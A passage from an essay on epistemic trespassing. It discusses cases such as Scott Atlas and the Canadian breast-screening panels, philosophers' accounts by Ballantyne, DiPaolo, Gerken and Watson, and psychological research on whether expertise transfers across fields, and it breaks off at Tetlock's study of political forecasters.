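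Scott Atlas is a less clear case. He is a neuroradiologist, a doctor who interprets scans of the brain and nervous system, and he once headed neuroradiology at Stanford. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist scrutinized for 'herd immunity' COVID theory* (2020), he had since moved to the Hoover Institution, a conservative think tank, and written papers on healthcare reform. In 2020 he often appeared on Fox News, where he questioned whether masks worked and called for schools to reopen. On 10 August President Trump made him an adviser on the pandemic.

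The following month, 78 researchers and doctors from Stanford's medical school accused him of "falsehoods and misrepresentations of science", according to Good Morning America's *Stanford colleagues warn Dr. Scott Atlas fosters falsehoods*. In October, 20 neuroradiologists, experts in his own field, published a letter of concern about his statements, according to AuntMinnie's *Neuroradiologists pen letter opposing Atlas*. They urged the public to look to specialists in infectious disease and epidemiology instead.

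Atlas made at least two kinds of claim. One was about whether masks slow the spread of a virus, which is a question for those specialists. Another was about whether a lockdown does more harm than good, which is a hybridized question. Michigan Public (2020) reported that he argued against lockdowns partly by pointing to economic damage, missed medical appointments and a rise in suicidal thoughts. He denied having urged the White House to pursue herd immunity, which means letting a population become immune through infection. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically be unable to judge whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the harms. So a virologist who defends a lockdown on television may be trespassing too. The charge against Atlas is stronger on masks than on lockdowns, because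 his work on health policy gave him some of the relevant knowledge about lockdowns.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Pseudo-expertise should not guide America's response to COVID-19* (2020), a group of epidemiologists who had been Atlas's colleagues wrote that they would not dare to advise the president about small strokes. But they conceded that they would not object to Atlas's advice on the pandemic if it rested on reliable science, so their complaint was mainly that the advice was bad. On DiPaolo's account, an outsider can wrong his listeners even with good advice, just as a driver who never checks the mirror is negligent even when he hits nobody.

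The two positions are closer if relying on reliable science means following the specialists. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, assumes that people do not trespass when they reach a conclusion by accepting someone else's testimony. Atlas could try this defence. When he resigned on 30 November, he said his views agreed with those of leading epidemiologists and medical scientists at universities such as Harvard and Oxford (AuntMinnie, *Atlas resigns as White House COVID-19 adviser*, 2020). But other specialists strongly disagreed, and an outsider who chooses between rival groups of specialists is again relying on his own judgment.

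It's also unclear how many people Atlas misled about his expertise. News reports often mentioned that he was a radiologist, and some of his supporters may have believed him because they already disliked lockdowns. DiPaolo's explanation applies to people who took Atlas for an authority on epidemics, but hardly applies to those who knew he wasn't one and agreed with him anyway. Still, his post at the White House may have suggested expertise beyond his training. The philosopher Neil Levy, whose argument *Weighing the costs* examines, holds that an invitation to speak at a selective academic venue is itself evidence that the speaker is worth hearing. A viewer could reasonably have drawn the same conclusion from Atlas's post.

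### Gerken's guideline on disclaimers

If the problem is that listeners mistake an outsider's opinion for an expert's, experts who speak outside their field could tell listeners that they are doing so. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposed this in *Expert Trespassing Testimony and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018). In *Trespassing Testimony in Scientific Collaboration*, he defines "expert trespassing testimony" as testimony by an expert in a field of expertise other than their own. His guideline is that when listeners are likely to take such testimony for expert testimony, or could reasonably do so, speakers should qualify it to indicate that it "does not amount to expert testimony".

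Gerken bases this on a moral assumption, which Satta sets out, that it is wrong to put people in circumstances that make it harder for them to form true beliefs if one could easily have avoided doing so. A speaker can add a disclaimer in a few words. The obligation is only *prima facie*, meaning a more important consideration can override it.

In one of Gerken's examples, a local news station interviews a meteorologist about global warming and asks how it will affect marine life. She specialises in the composition of the atmosphere, so the question is outside her speciality. She answers anyway, and viewers have no reason to think she knows less about marine life than about the atmosphere. Under the guideline she could still answer, but she would begin with something like "This is outside the bounds of my expertise, but I think that...".

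Satta notes that the guideline can be read in two ways. It could mean that a speaker who adds the disclaimer has done nothing wrong. It could also mean that she may still be at fault for giving the opinion, and that the disclaimer only makes this less bad, as when a hit-and-run driver calls an ambulance. DiPaolo's account supports the first reading when the disclaimer works, because listeners who have understood it can't easily mistake her opinion for an expert's. Ballantyne would still object if the meteorologist was very confident about the fish, because warning viewers doesn't give her better grounds for her opinion.

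A disclaimer has to be fairly specific to work. "I'm no expert" can sound like modesty when a famous scientist says it, and listeners may even trust the speaker more. The meteorologist would do better to say that she studies the atmosphere, that she has done no research on sea life and that a marine biologist could answer the question properly. This tells viewers which claim to treat with caution and whom to ask instead. One of the climate scientists in *Advocacy* wanted colleagues to make this kind of disclaimer, and warned that speakers who don't lose credibility even on subjects they know about.

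Listeners also have to hear the disclaimer and remember it. Satta argues that jurors may easily miss or forget it, and that the rules on expert witnesses undermine it even if they don't. On television, an editor can cut the disclaimer from the start of an answer, and viewers who repeat the claim to their friends will probably leave it out.

The cases of Seitz and Atlas are only weak evidence about whether warnings work, because the warnings came from other people. The petition eventually claimed more than 31,000 signatures despite the Academy's statement. Atlas's critics published their letters while he was still in office, but the following March he sat on a panel assembled by Florida's governor, where he said there was "no evidence that a mask mandate has worked", according to Radiology Business' *Controversial radiologist Scott Atlas still dispensing COVID-19 advice in Florida*. Perhaps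 people ignored the warnings, but many may never have heard them, or may have distrusted the critics more than the man they criticised. A warning from the speakers themselves would avoid this distrust of critics, but the experts who most need to give one don't think they have left their field.

### What silence would cost

Some experts might respond by refusing to discuss anything outside their speciality. The meteorologist's viewers would then learn nothing about marine life unless the station found another guest, who might be less scrupulous. Several of the scientists interviewed for *Advocacy* thought their training might allow them to speak about neighbouring fields much better than a layperson could, though less well than a specialist. They also found it hard to say where one area of expertise ends and another begins. A scientist who wanted to be sure of staying within her expertise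 would therefore have to avoid some topics she is qualified to discuss.

*Friend or Foe?* (2023) recommends treating trespassers more charitably and teaching the public to tell correct information from false. Education may help people spot crude falsehoods, but it cannot make them experts in every field, so they will remain vulnerable in the way DiPaolo describes. In Noahpinion, Smith asks why philosophers of religion should own a subject that clergy or sociologists may know as much about. Gerken's guideline raises the same problem, because speakers must know which experts a question belongs to before they can say they are not among them.

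Experts can often avoid both silence and trespassing by reporting what the specialists think. The meteorologist could tell viewers what marine biologists have found and say that she is relying on them. If she disagrees with them, she can say so. Pauling could have told patients that he was a chemist, that two randomized trials had found no benefit and that he suspected the trials were flawed. Patients would have heard his hypothesis along with the main reason to doubt it. He would have persuaded fewer of them, but on DiPaolo's view he had no right to the extra influence.

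### Trespassers who keep quiet

DiPaolo's account has much less bearing on trespassers who keep their opinions to themselves. A chemist who privately decides that the cancer specialists are wrong is trespassing by definition, because he has passed judgment outside his field, but he has misled nobody. DiPaolo could reply that the chemist is merely making the bus driver's mistake, and commits the special wrong of trespassing only when he speaks. This is consistent, but it means that trespassing as Ballantyne defines it doesn't always involve the wrong that DiPaolo describes.

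The same is true of an expert who trespasses in front of specialists. If Seitz had presented his doubts only to climate scientists, they could have checked his claims themselves, and he would have had little authority over them to abuse. But his judgment would have been just as poorly informed, and Ballantyne could still criticise him for that, regardless of the audience.

Private judgments can also do harm. If the chemist gets cancer, he may refuse chemotherapy because he trusts vitamin C more than his doctors.

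## The view that crossing between fields is often justified

The best-known trespassers are experts who went badly wrong outside their field, but experts also cross into other fields every day without anyone objecting. A nurse questions a surgeon's plan, for example, or a plumber tells an architect that her design leaves no room for the pipes. Watson argues from cases like these that experts are often justified in speaking on a neighbouring field's questions, and that nobody should treat every crossing as suspicious until the expert has explained it.

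Watson likens Ballantyne's view to a Western, in which a stranger who rides onto someone's land has to state his business to an armed owner. He prefers the image of neighboring farmers. A farmer who walks over to point out a neighbor's failed crop needs no special permission, because both know how farms work. Watson calls the justified movement of experts between fields "epistemic neighborliness". He thinks most crossings are of this kind, but he offers this as a hypothesis and has not counted them.

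### Overlapping and nested fields

Watson makes three assumptions. Competence in a field lies on a continuum from complete novice to leading specialist. Most people have some competence in several fields, like a cardiologist who is also a good woodworker and a passable car mechanic. Finally, fields can overlap or nest. Lung medicine and pharmacology overlap because both require extensive knowledge of what drugs do and how they interact. The use of ventilators, the machines that help patients breathe, is nested inside lung medicine.

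Watson concludes that experts have authority in a neighbouring field to the degree that their competence in their own field is also competence in that one. This differs from the defence that skills transfer. A lung specialist who judges the dose of a drug learned about the drug as part of lung medicine, so she isn't transferring a skill to another field. She may know more about the drug than some people in the other field. In one of Watson's examples, an experienced neurosurgeon corrects a junior doctor in palliative care who has miscalculated a dose of pain medication.

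The overlap also affects how confident an expert should be. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a lung specialist is right about 90% of the drug questions inside the overlap and 55% of those outside it, and that 60% of drug questions fall inside. Her average is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.76. She should be 76% confident in each answer only if she can't tell whether the question falls inside the overlap. If she can tell, she should be 90% confident in her answers inside it and treat those outside it as little better than guesses. If she lowered her confidence about pharmacology in general, she would be too timid inside the overlap and could still be too bold outside it.

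Ballantyne could accept nearly all of this. A lung specialist who can competently answer a question about drugs is, on his definition of a field, an expert on that question and isn't trespassing. Watson grants that his explanation is so far consistent with Ballantyne's view. They disagree about questions just beyond the overlap. Watson thinks a lung specialist may tell a pharmacist "That's not right!" about a fairly elementary point of pharmacology outside her own expertise, provided she understands how pharmacologists use evidence. The pharmacist should take the objection seriously, but the lung specialist has good reason to trust a pharmacist who has specialised reasons for disagreeing. She is entitled to raise the objection and get an answer, but not to be believed.

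Watson extends the idea to experts whose fields barely overlap but who share a project, such as building a skyscraper. An electrician may have no idea how a structural engineer does his job and still have to tell him that a plan won't work. This example supports Watson's case less well, because an electrician who explains what the wiring needs is still speaking within his own field.

### The haematologist, the family doctor and the lawyer

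Watson's main example is a haematologist who turned down a bone marrow transplant because the patient was too badly nourished. She would begin to trespass if she rejected the transplant because she thought this type of cancer wouldn't respond to it. Even her actual reason is worth discussing with the cancer specialist, who may have seen badly nourished patients made fit for a transplant.

Watson supports the example with studies of medical teams in which team-based practice cut medical errors by around 20% and deaths by between 15% and 50% depending on the type of unit. However, at least two of the works he cites evaluated teamwork training, which can help simply because people pass on information more reliably, even if each still speaks only about their own speciality. The figures show that specialists should talk to one another, but they don't isolate the benefit of letting one specialist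 overrule another.

The family doctor is a harder case because she regularly tells patients that there is no evidence that vaccines cause autism, yet she is not an expert in virology, epidemiology or public health. Watson admits that many professionals could read the published studies without being able to speak expertly about them. He thinks the family doctor can speak with authority because her training lets her follow the research and know which specialists to trust, and because the vast majority of those specialists agree. Her authority therefore depends largely on theirs, and would not extend to telling patients that the specialists had missed a danger or to devising her own vaccination schedule.

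Watson contrasts her with Andrew Wakefield, whose fraudulent paper of 1998 linked autism to the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Wakefield was a gastroenterologist, a specialist in the digestive system. Watson allows that his field probably overlaps with immunology to some degree, so Wakefield was a neighbour too. What made him a trespasser was that he used his standing as a physician to speak as if he were a research immunologist. An overlap between two fields gives an expert authority only over claims that fall inside it. (The fraud is a separate offence, and would have been just as bad in an immunologist.)

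A hospital lawyer can say with authority when a patient counts as dead by neurological criteria, because those criteria appear in hospital policies that lawyers help to write. Watson says she would be trespassing if she commented on ventilator settings, the dose of a pain medication or the choice of sedative. When talking with a family, the lawyer can explain which tests the policy requires before doctors declare a patient dead, but if the family asks whether a sedative could have distorted the results, she should refer the question to a doctor.

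In all three cases, the experts have to recognise for themselves where the overlap between fields ends. Watson says they have a responsibility to know this, and he counts crossing a border as trespassing only if the border is clear enough for an expert to recognise. Pauling had relevant expertise in the chemistry of ascorbic acid, but he did not recognise where his competence ended.

### Knowing whom to take seriously

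Suppose a statistician with no medical background reads every published trial of a heart drug. She has the evidence and can analyse it, but Levy and Varley also require her to know how and to whom to defer, which she doesn't yet. She can meet this condition without accepting whatever cardiologists believe, as long as she is suitably cautious if she disagrees with them.

Levy and Varley call this sense of how to defer "the guardrails". They regard it as largely know-how that people acquire through long experience in a field. The statistician may not know, for example, that cardiologists stopped trusting one of the trials years ago, or that an objection she has thought of has a standard answer. She may not find either fact in the papers, because people in the field take them for granted.

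Trespassers almost always lack this know-how. So although Levy and Varley credit more outsiders with the skills than Ballantyne does, they agree with him that few have everything they need. Watson's neighbours are the most likely exceptions. A family doctor who has followed specialists' advice for twenty years, and seen how it turned out, has probably learned whose opinion counts on vaccines, unlike a physicist who took up the subject last month.

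The requirement is harder to apply to a new problem, because nobody has long experience of it. *Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* argues that experts in fields other than epidemiology had unusual responsibilities regarding the coronavirus, and that conduct that would be irresponsible on the subject of vaccination might even be obligatory in that case. Watson notes that in 2020 specialists in viruses and epidemics had not settled how much masks would help or whether the virus spread through the air. An outsider who questioned official advice on masks that year was not disputing decades of evidence, as an outsider who questions the measles vaccine is. But the specialists still knew a good deal about how other viruses behave, so there was much on which the outsider could defer to them.

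Someone who learns from a field whom to take seriously may also learn its blind spots. If cardiologists had all overlooked the same flaw, a statistician who had absorbed their sense of which questions were worth asking might overlook it too.

### The InnoCentive contests

The best evidence that outsiders can be useful comes from InnoCentive, a company started by the drug maker Eli Lilly. Its website publishes scientific problems from firms' laboratories and offers prizes for solutions. In *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) studied 166 problems from 26 firms, posted between June 2001 and January 2005 with prizes of $2,000 to $105,000. Most of the firms had already tried to solve their problems themselves, some for years. The site put the problems before more than 80,000 scientists, who solved 49 of them, or just under 30%.

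One firm could not work out whether an abnormality in a drug study was a sign of poisoning, even after consulting leading toxicologists inside and outside the company. Within weeks of the problem appearing on the site, a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the study of the structure of proteins, solved it with methods common in her field. She would not normally have come across a toxicology problem.

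Lakhani and colleagues also surveyed 993 people who had submitted solutions, asking how far the problem lay from their own field, and 357 replied. The further away solvers placed it, the more likely they were to have won. Those who placed it completely outside their field had a 10% higher probability of winning, with other factors held constant. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, analysed the same contests and reported the same pattern. They suggest that people from another field see a problem differently and try methods that insiders wouldn't think of.

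Solvers who had declared fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. Winners spent an average of 74 hours on a problem, about twice as long as the others, and nearly three quarters of them built at least partly on existing solutions, either their own or other people's. The typical successful outsider seems to have been a specialist who recognised that a method she already knew would work on someone else's problem.

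The evidence for the effect of distance is weaker than the evidence for the number of problems solved. Solvers judged the distance themselves, and the percentages that Lakhani and colleagues report suggest that only about 40 of those who replied had won. The firms had mostly tried their own specialists first, so the contests left out the problems that insiders found easy. Outsiders may do better than insiders on the remaining problems but much worse on a field's questions in general. Lakhani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no basis for comparing the contests with ordinary laboratory work. Two of the four researchers worked for InnoCentive.

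A firm also checked each solution before relying on it. For 58% of the problems, solvers had to supply something they had already tested by experiment, such as a chemical or a laboratory procedure. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe the review as blind and stress that such contests need clear criteria for success. If an answer was wrong, the firm lost little more than the time spent assessing it. The firm's scientists could examine a crystallographer's explanation, so the firm did not have to decide whether she was an authority on toxicology. Watson makes the same point when he treats this review as a kind of easement.

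The same was true of the prize that the British Parliament offered in 1714, which Jeppesen and Lakhani give as a historical precedent. It promised up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomy could provide a solution, but the practical solution was a clock built by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker. Parliament had specified how accurate a method had to be, so Harrison's clock could succeed without anyone taking his word over Newton's.

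People who listen to a trespasser in public usually have no such protection. Pauling's readers could not test vitamin C themselves, and he recommended it for cancer before the Mayo Clinic had reported its first trial. If he had entered it in a contest, to be used only if it passed, DiPaolo would have had no complaint about misled patients.

### Forgotten failures

In Noahpinion, Smith lists outsiders who succeeded. The mathematician John von Neumann contributed to economics, the brewer Gosset to statistics, and the physicist Richard Feynman to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued that masks were useful, against the guidance of the World Health Organization and the American public health agency, which later adopted her view.

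The best reply to such a list is that people remember the outsiders who succeeded and forget most of those who failed. Tufekci was one of many people without training in epidemiology who contradicted the specialists that spring. Her success shows that an outsider can be right, but we would need to know how many of the others were wrong to judge how far to trust the next one. Smith acknowledges that cranks also played down the virus and spread false claims about vaccines, but he doesn't estimate how many there were for each outsider who was right.

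InnoCentive is unusual because it kept a record of the failures. Each problem attracted about 10 submissions on average, and the firms gave 75 awards for some 1,660 submissions, or about one in 22. Some of the losing solutions may have been sound but second best, and many came from people close to the problem's field. Still, even if a solver from a distant field had a chance of winning ten percentage points higher than someone close to the problem, she would have been much more likely to lose than to win. It was sensible for her to submit her idea without being confident that it would succeed, which fits Ballantyne's advice to outsiders.

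Critics of trespassing also choose their examples selectively. Pauling's error about cancer is famous because he had already won two Nobel Prizes. The successes of Watson's neighbours, such as a haematologist who spares a patient a hopeless transplant, go unrecorded, as do the failures of obscure outsiders. Neither side can therefore use its anecdotes to estimate how often trespassing succeeds.

### Trespassers and squatters

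Smith's other objection is that a group may occupy a field without having the competence it claims, and then denounce anyone who points this out as a trespasser. He calls this "epistemic squatting", turning the property metaphor against the people who use it. It can happen because experts usually certify one another. They cite each other's papers, promote each other as authorities and deny that outsiders can judge their competence. This has worked very well in many sciences, but a group with little real knowledge could do the same.

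One of Smith's examples is string theory, a branch of theoretical physics. He says its practitioners were acclaimed for decades while repeatedly and falsely promising that experiments would be able to test it. Another example is the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members won Nobel Prizes for models that, in his view, bore little resemblance to reality. He thinks their advice probably helped persuade governments to hold back spending that economies needed after the financial crisis. Members of both groups would reject his description, and a reader who knows neither subject can't judge whether it is fair.

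In some fields, Smith distinguishes experts from cranks by their practical results. Chemists, for example, can make useful things happen with chemicals and tell other people how to repeat them. Literature, religion and philosophy have no test this clear, so he expects squatters to be more common there. Richard Dawkins has written mainly about religion for more than a decade, which might make him a scholar of it by now. Several of Smith's readers also told him that many scholars in religious studies regard philosophers of religion as the trespassers. Ballantyne's test is competence, which neither years of writing nor a professorship in the subject guarantees. But that doesn't settle who is qualified to judge competence when the field's own members are under suspicion.

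By Smith's account, scholars in adjacent fields were mainly responsible for exposing both string theory and freshwater economics. They were Watson's neighbours, close enough to follow the arguments and independent enough to attack them. Smith adds that other economists had refuted the freshwater models for years without much effect, and that the critics prevailed only when they took their case to the public. This is uncomfortable for DiPaolo, since it means that speaking to people who cannot check what they are told may sometimes be the only way to dislodge a group of false experts. It should worry Smith too, because Pauling also thought that specialists were suppressing the truth and took his case to the public. Even if a field is full of squatters, the outsider who attacks them may not know any better.

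### The Canadian breast-screening panels

In Canada, two groups of medical experts have each treated the other as unfit to decide whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care recommended against them in 2018. In *How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, the radiologist Appavoo (2022) accuses the panel behind that guideline of epistemic trespassing. She writes that kidney specialists chaired the breast-screening panels of both 2011 and 2018, and that the teams included no radiologist, breast surgeon or oncologist. Such specialists could comment mainly through an emailed form.

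Her chief evidence that this did harm is the panel's continued use of the Canadian National Breast Screening Studies (the CNBSS of her title). Researchers were supposed to assign women to mammography or usual care at random. In the study of women in their forties, 19 of the 24 late-stage cancers were in the mammography group. One calculation put the probability of such an imbalance arising by chance at about 3 in 1,000. Witnesses have since reported that staff at some sites steered women with symptoms into that group. If they did, more women in it would have died whether or not mammograms save lives. Appavoo, who co-wrote some of the papers reporting these accounts, thinks breast cancer specialists would have made sure the panel knew about the problem.

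The argument supports radiologists less than it seems to. An uneven split between two randomized groups is a flaw in the design or conduct of a trial, and judging such flaws is a methodologist's job. Appavoo wonders why the "statistics and epidemiology experts writing guidelines" did not exclude the study. If that was a mistake, they made it within their own field. They also had some support for their decision. In 2016 the equivalent American task force counted the Canadian studies among those that gave the "least-biased estimates". An earlier inquiry into the randomization had also satisfied the people who relied on the studies, although Appavoo objects that it covered only 3 of the 15 sites and interviewed no staff.

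Appavoo also criticises the panel for leaving out a large Canadian study in which women who attended screening were 40% less likely to die of breast cancer. A methodologist has good reason to be wary of that comparison. The women were not randomly assigned to screening, and those who attend may differ from those who don't, much as Cameron's patients differed from the past patients he compared them with. Appavoo's better point is that the panel accepted such studies as evidence of screening's harms but excluded them as evidence of its benefits.

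The panel was accused of shutting out the experts, and its stated reason for doing so was to avoid conflicts of interest. When specialists signed an open letter against the guideline, the task force's chair at the time said of them, "They earn a living carrying out imaging services", and added that some also earned money from companies that make the equipment. This comes close to accusing radiologists of squatting, since it implies that they defend their territory partly because they profit from it. Appavoo calls the remark an attack on the specialists that doesn't answer their arguments. She says most Canadian specialists have long waiting lists and little need for more patients. But she then makes an argument about motives herself, saying that the largest financial interest belongs to the government, which pays for screening and also funds the task force.

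*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that comparing the two sides' interests also takes expertise, so an outsider can't easily choose between them that way. An outsider can't rely on job titles either, because a kidney specialist may have spent years learning to assess trials, which makes assessing them part of her home field, while a radiologist may know little about randomization. Appavoo maintains that clinical practice does not accept recommendations that doctors make outside their speciality, but Watson's family doctor makes such recommendations every day.

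Whether to screen women in their forties is a hybridized question because it requires both a radiologist, who knows what mammograms can detect and how a trial clinic works in practice, and a methodologist, who knows what we can still learn from a flawed trial. Appavoo notes that a widely used standard for guidelines recommends including specialists and patients as advisers. A panel could follow it by questioning radiologists in person about the evidence while leaving the final vote to people who don't earn money from imaging.

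## Whether skill carries over to a new field, and whether experts notice when it does not

A kidney specialist who judges a breast-screening trial is assuming that her skills apply there. In the earlier illustration, t stood for the chance that an expert's competence carries over to a new question. Ballantyne's advice to give up confident answers makes most sense if t is usually low. DiPaolo's charge of neglect depends on whether experts could be expected to notice that they had left their field.

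Psychologists have studied both questions for decades, but few studies have given accomplished researchers a problem outside their field, and most of those were small.

### Near and far transfer

Transfer is the successful use of something learned in one setting in a new one. Ballantyne describes a classic experiment from 1908, which two researchers repeated in 1941 with boys at an elementary school in Cincinnati. The boys had to hit a small underwater target with an air gun. Light bends as it leaves water, so a boy who aimed where the target seemed to be would almost certainly miss. The researchers explained this to one group, chosen at random, and told the others only to hit the target. When they moved the target to a different depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it.

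These boys didn't have to transfer their knowledge very far. Ballantyne adopts Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci's (2002) way of describing this distance, which separates what a person transfers, such as a principle or a rule of thumb, from the context in which the person uses it. The context includes the subject matter, the physical place, the time that has passed and the purpose of the task. Transfer is near if the old and new contexts are alike in these respects and far if they are not. The boys had the same gun, the same kind of target and the same purpose, and little time had passed. An astrophysicist who takes up the philosophy of mind changes the subject, the kind of evidence and the standard of success.

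Even a change of subject can stop transfer. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle known as the radiation problem. A patient has a tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would leave the tumour unharmed. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students had just read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups and sending them in along different roads. Most of these students didn't think to use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help, and then most solved the problem.

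So the students had the knowledge they needed but failed to see that it applied. The InnoCentive contests got around this by showing each problem to thousands of scientists, only one of whom had to notice the resemblance. An expert who enters another field alone has to notice it without that help.

People can also apply a skill where it doesn't belong. Ballantyne cites a study in which researchers included an absurd question among middle-school pupils' ordinary mathematics problems: if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, how old is the captain? About three quarters of the pupils gave a number. One pupil who answered 36 explained that adding is what you do in problems like this. The pupils made no mistake in their arithmetic, and a trespasser can likewise apply a method correctly but answer the wrong question.

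Ballantyne notes that researchers are often pessimistic about far transfer, and a large later synthesis supports them. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2019) combined the results of earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments). The programmes tried to improve people's general abilities through activities such as memory exercises, video games, music or chess. People got better at tasks like those they had practised, but the benefits for dissimilar tasks were close to zero once the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results.

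This is strong evidence against the idea that hard mental work in one area makes people generally cleverer, but weaker evidence about trespassing. The participants were mostly children and ordinary adults who trained for a limited time, whereas a scientist has spent decades learning how to test a claim. Trespassers who say in their defense that their skills transfer usually mean this kind of skill, not a better memory.

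### Chemists, political scientists and Soviet farms

James Voss and colleagues (1983) tested experts outside their field, in a study that Schunn and Anderson (1999) describe in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*. Voss's team asked participants to imagine running the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture after several years of low crop productivity, and to explain how they would raise it. Some participants were political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union. Others were political scientists who specialised in another region, such as Latin America, or members of a chemistry department. The rest were undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

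Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was before proposing a few abstract solutions. The chemists and the undergraduates spent little time on this and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. The political scientists from other specialities therefore kept only part of their advantage, while the chemists seemed to have none, even though they were professional scientists.

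Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the relevant skills but lacked the knowledge to use them. A chemist who knows that a good argument needs several steps still can't supply them if he knows nothing about collective farms. The distinction matters for understanding what expertise consists of, but it makes little difference to a minister deciding whether to take the chemist's advice.

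In a second study that Schunn and Anderson describe, Jan Maarten Schraagen (1993) used a problem closer to the participants' own work. He asked people to design a study of how Coca-Cola tastes to people compared with Pepsi and a shop's own brand. Psychologists who didn't study the senses designed their experiments about as systematically as those who did, and far more systematically than students. But when specialists in the senses rated the designs, they gave much higher marks to those by fellow specialists. The other psychologists' designs were logical but, for practical reasons, unlikely to work.

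### Ten psychologists and a question about memory

According to *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, experts differ from novices in their extensive knowledge, which affects what they notice and how they interpret it, and not simply in their better general strategies. If this knowledge fully explains the difference, very little skill should carry over to a new field. Schunn and Anderson tested this by examining particular research skills individually.

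They recruited four psychologists who did much of their research on memory, six social and developmental psychologists who had done little or none, and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. The two groups of psychologists had published similar numbers of journal articles, averaging 41 and 36, but the memory specialists averaged 20 publications on memory and the others 1.5.

Participants all investigated why people remember material better when they spread their study over time. Schunn and Anderson gave them two possible explanations. In the first, memories become attached to the circumstances in which people study, and because circumstances change over time, spaced study attaches a memory to a wider range of them. In the second, the mind adjusts how quickly it forgets something to how often that thing turns up. Participants had up to 40 minutes to design experiments on a computer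 by setting six variables, such as the gap between study sessions and the type of memory test. The program gave them simulated results based on existing research, and they could then design another experiment.

Schunn and Anderson classed ten of the skills they measured as general to science, including testing the theories at issue, choosing conditions different enough to show an effect and ignoring small random variations. The outsiders did about as well on these skills as the memory researchers, and both groups did far better than the undergraduates. All ten psychologists mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Among the undergraduates, 64% of those with higher mathematics scores and 6% of the others mentioned them at any point while designing experiments. More than a third of the undergraduates relied on opinion alone to defend a conclusion about at least one theory,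 but none of the psychologists did.

Three other skills depended on knowing about memory. The specialists knew, for instance, that results often change with the type of test, and they avoided experiments so easy or so hard that nearly everyone would get the same score. The outsiders did no better than the undergraduates on these skills. The difference also affected the participants' conclusions. All four memory researchers found that the theory about circumstances was wrong in the simulated data, but far fewer of the other participants did.

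This is the best evidence that some research skills carry over, but it comes from only ten psychologists, four in one expert group and six in the other. Schunn and Anderson found no difference between the two groups on general skills, but they could easily have missed one with so few people. To compensate, they used an unusually loose standard for marking a difference as worth attention, which makes some of the smaller differences unreliable. The large gap between psychologists and undergraduates is harder to dismiss. It doesn't seem to reflect intelligence alone, since the undergraduates who were better at mathematics scored only slightly higher overall than the rest.

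The outsiders also had an easier task than most trespassers. They were still psychologists, although Schunn and Anderson stress that cognitive and social psychologists attend different conferences, publish in different journals and ask different questions. Schunn and Anderson deliberately chose a problem without technical jargon, and they showed both theories and all the variables on the screen. A physicist who takes up climate science has to work out for himself which theories are serious and which variables matter. If he gets that wrong, his skill in designing experiments won't help much.

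### Historians outside their period

Wineburg (1991), in *On the Reading of Historical Texts*, asked eight historians and eight able high-school students to think aloud as they read documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first battle of the American Revolutionary War. Four of the historians specialised in American history. The others included a medievalist, who answered only a third of the questions in a short quiz on the period.

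One document was a letter that Joseph Warren, a leader of the Massachusetts colonists, sent to Benjamin Franklin in London. The medievalist knew few of the facts, but he saw that Warren was trying to win over English readers by professing loyalty to the king while blaming the king's government. A historian familiar with the colonial period read Warren's mention of the "sister colonies" as an appeal to the other colonies as well, because he knew how hard it had been to unite them.

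The historians also ranked an extract from a school textbook as the least trustworthy document, below one from a novel, because the textbook contradicted the accounts of witnesses on both sides. One student with perfect grades ranked it as the most trustworthy and thought it was "just reporting the facts". Historians seem to keep the habit of asking who wrote a document and why, even outside their specialty. Ballantyne reports that the specialists in American history still did better than the other historians.

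Wineburg (1998), in *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, studied two equally senior historians as they read seven 19th-century documents to find out what Lincoln thought about race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the American Civil War. The other was a professor of American history who had not studied that period extensively since his graduate examinations.

The specialist identified the main issues within four minutes, and the other historian took 43. He soon got confused, but he went back to earlier documents 20 times, compared with the specialist's three. He eventually noticed that a defender of slavery had appealed to God to justify it, while Lincoln had based his case on the natural rights in the Declaration of Independence. This brought him to roughly the interpretation the specialist had started with. Wineburg had earlier given the same documents to 14 college students training to be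 teachers. Some took Lincoln's words at face value, and others explained his apparent contradictions by comparing him with modern politicians and their speechwriters.

A study of two historians can't show how often outsiders succeed. Wineburg wanted to test the specialist on documents from the other man's period too, but neither historian had time. That would have helped to separate the effect of knowing about Lincoln from other differences between the two men. Wineburg also chose the documents and labelled each with its source. The outsider could make sense of them because everything he needed was in a small pile in front of him. In an archive he would have had to know which documents to look for, and in a public debate he might have stopped reading after the first one.

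### Political forecasters

The largest study of experts inside and outside their speciality gave a different result. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for events such as a change of government or a rise in military spending, both in countries they specialised in and in others.

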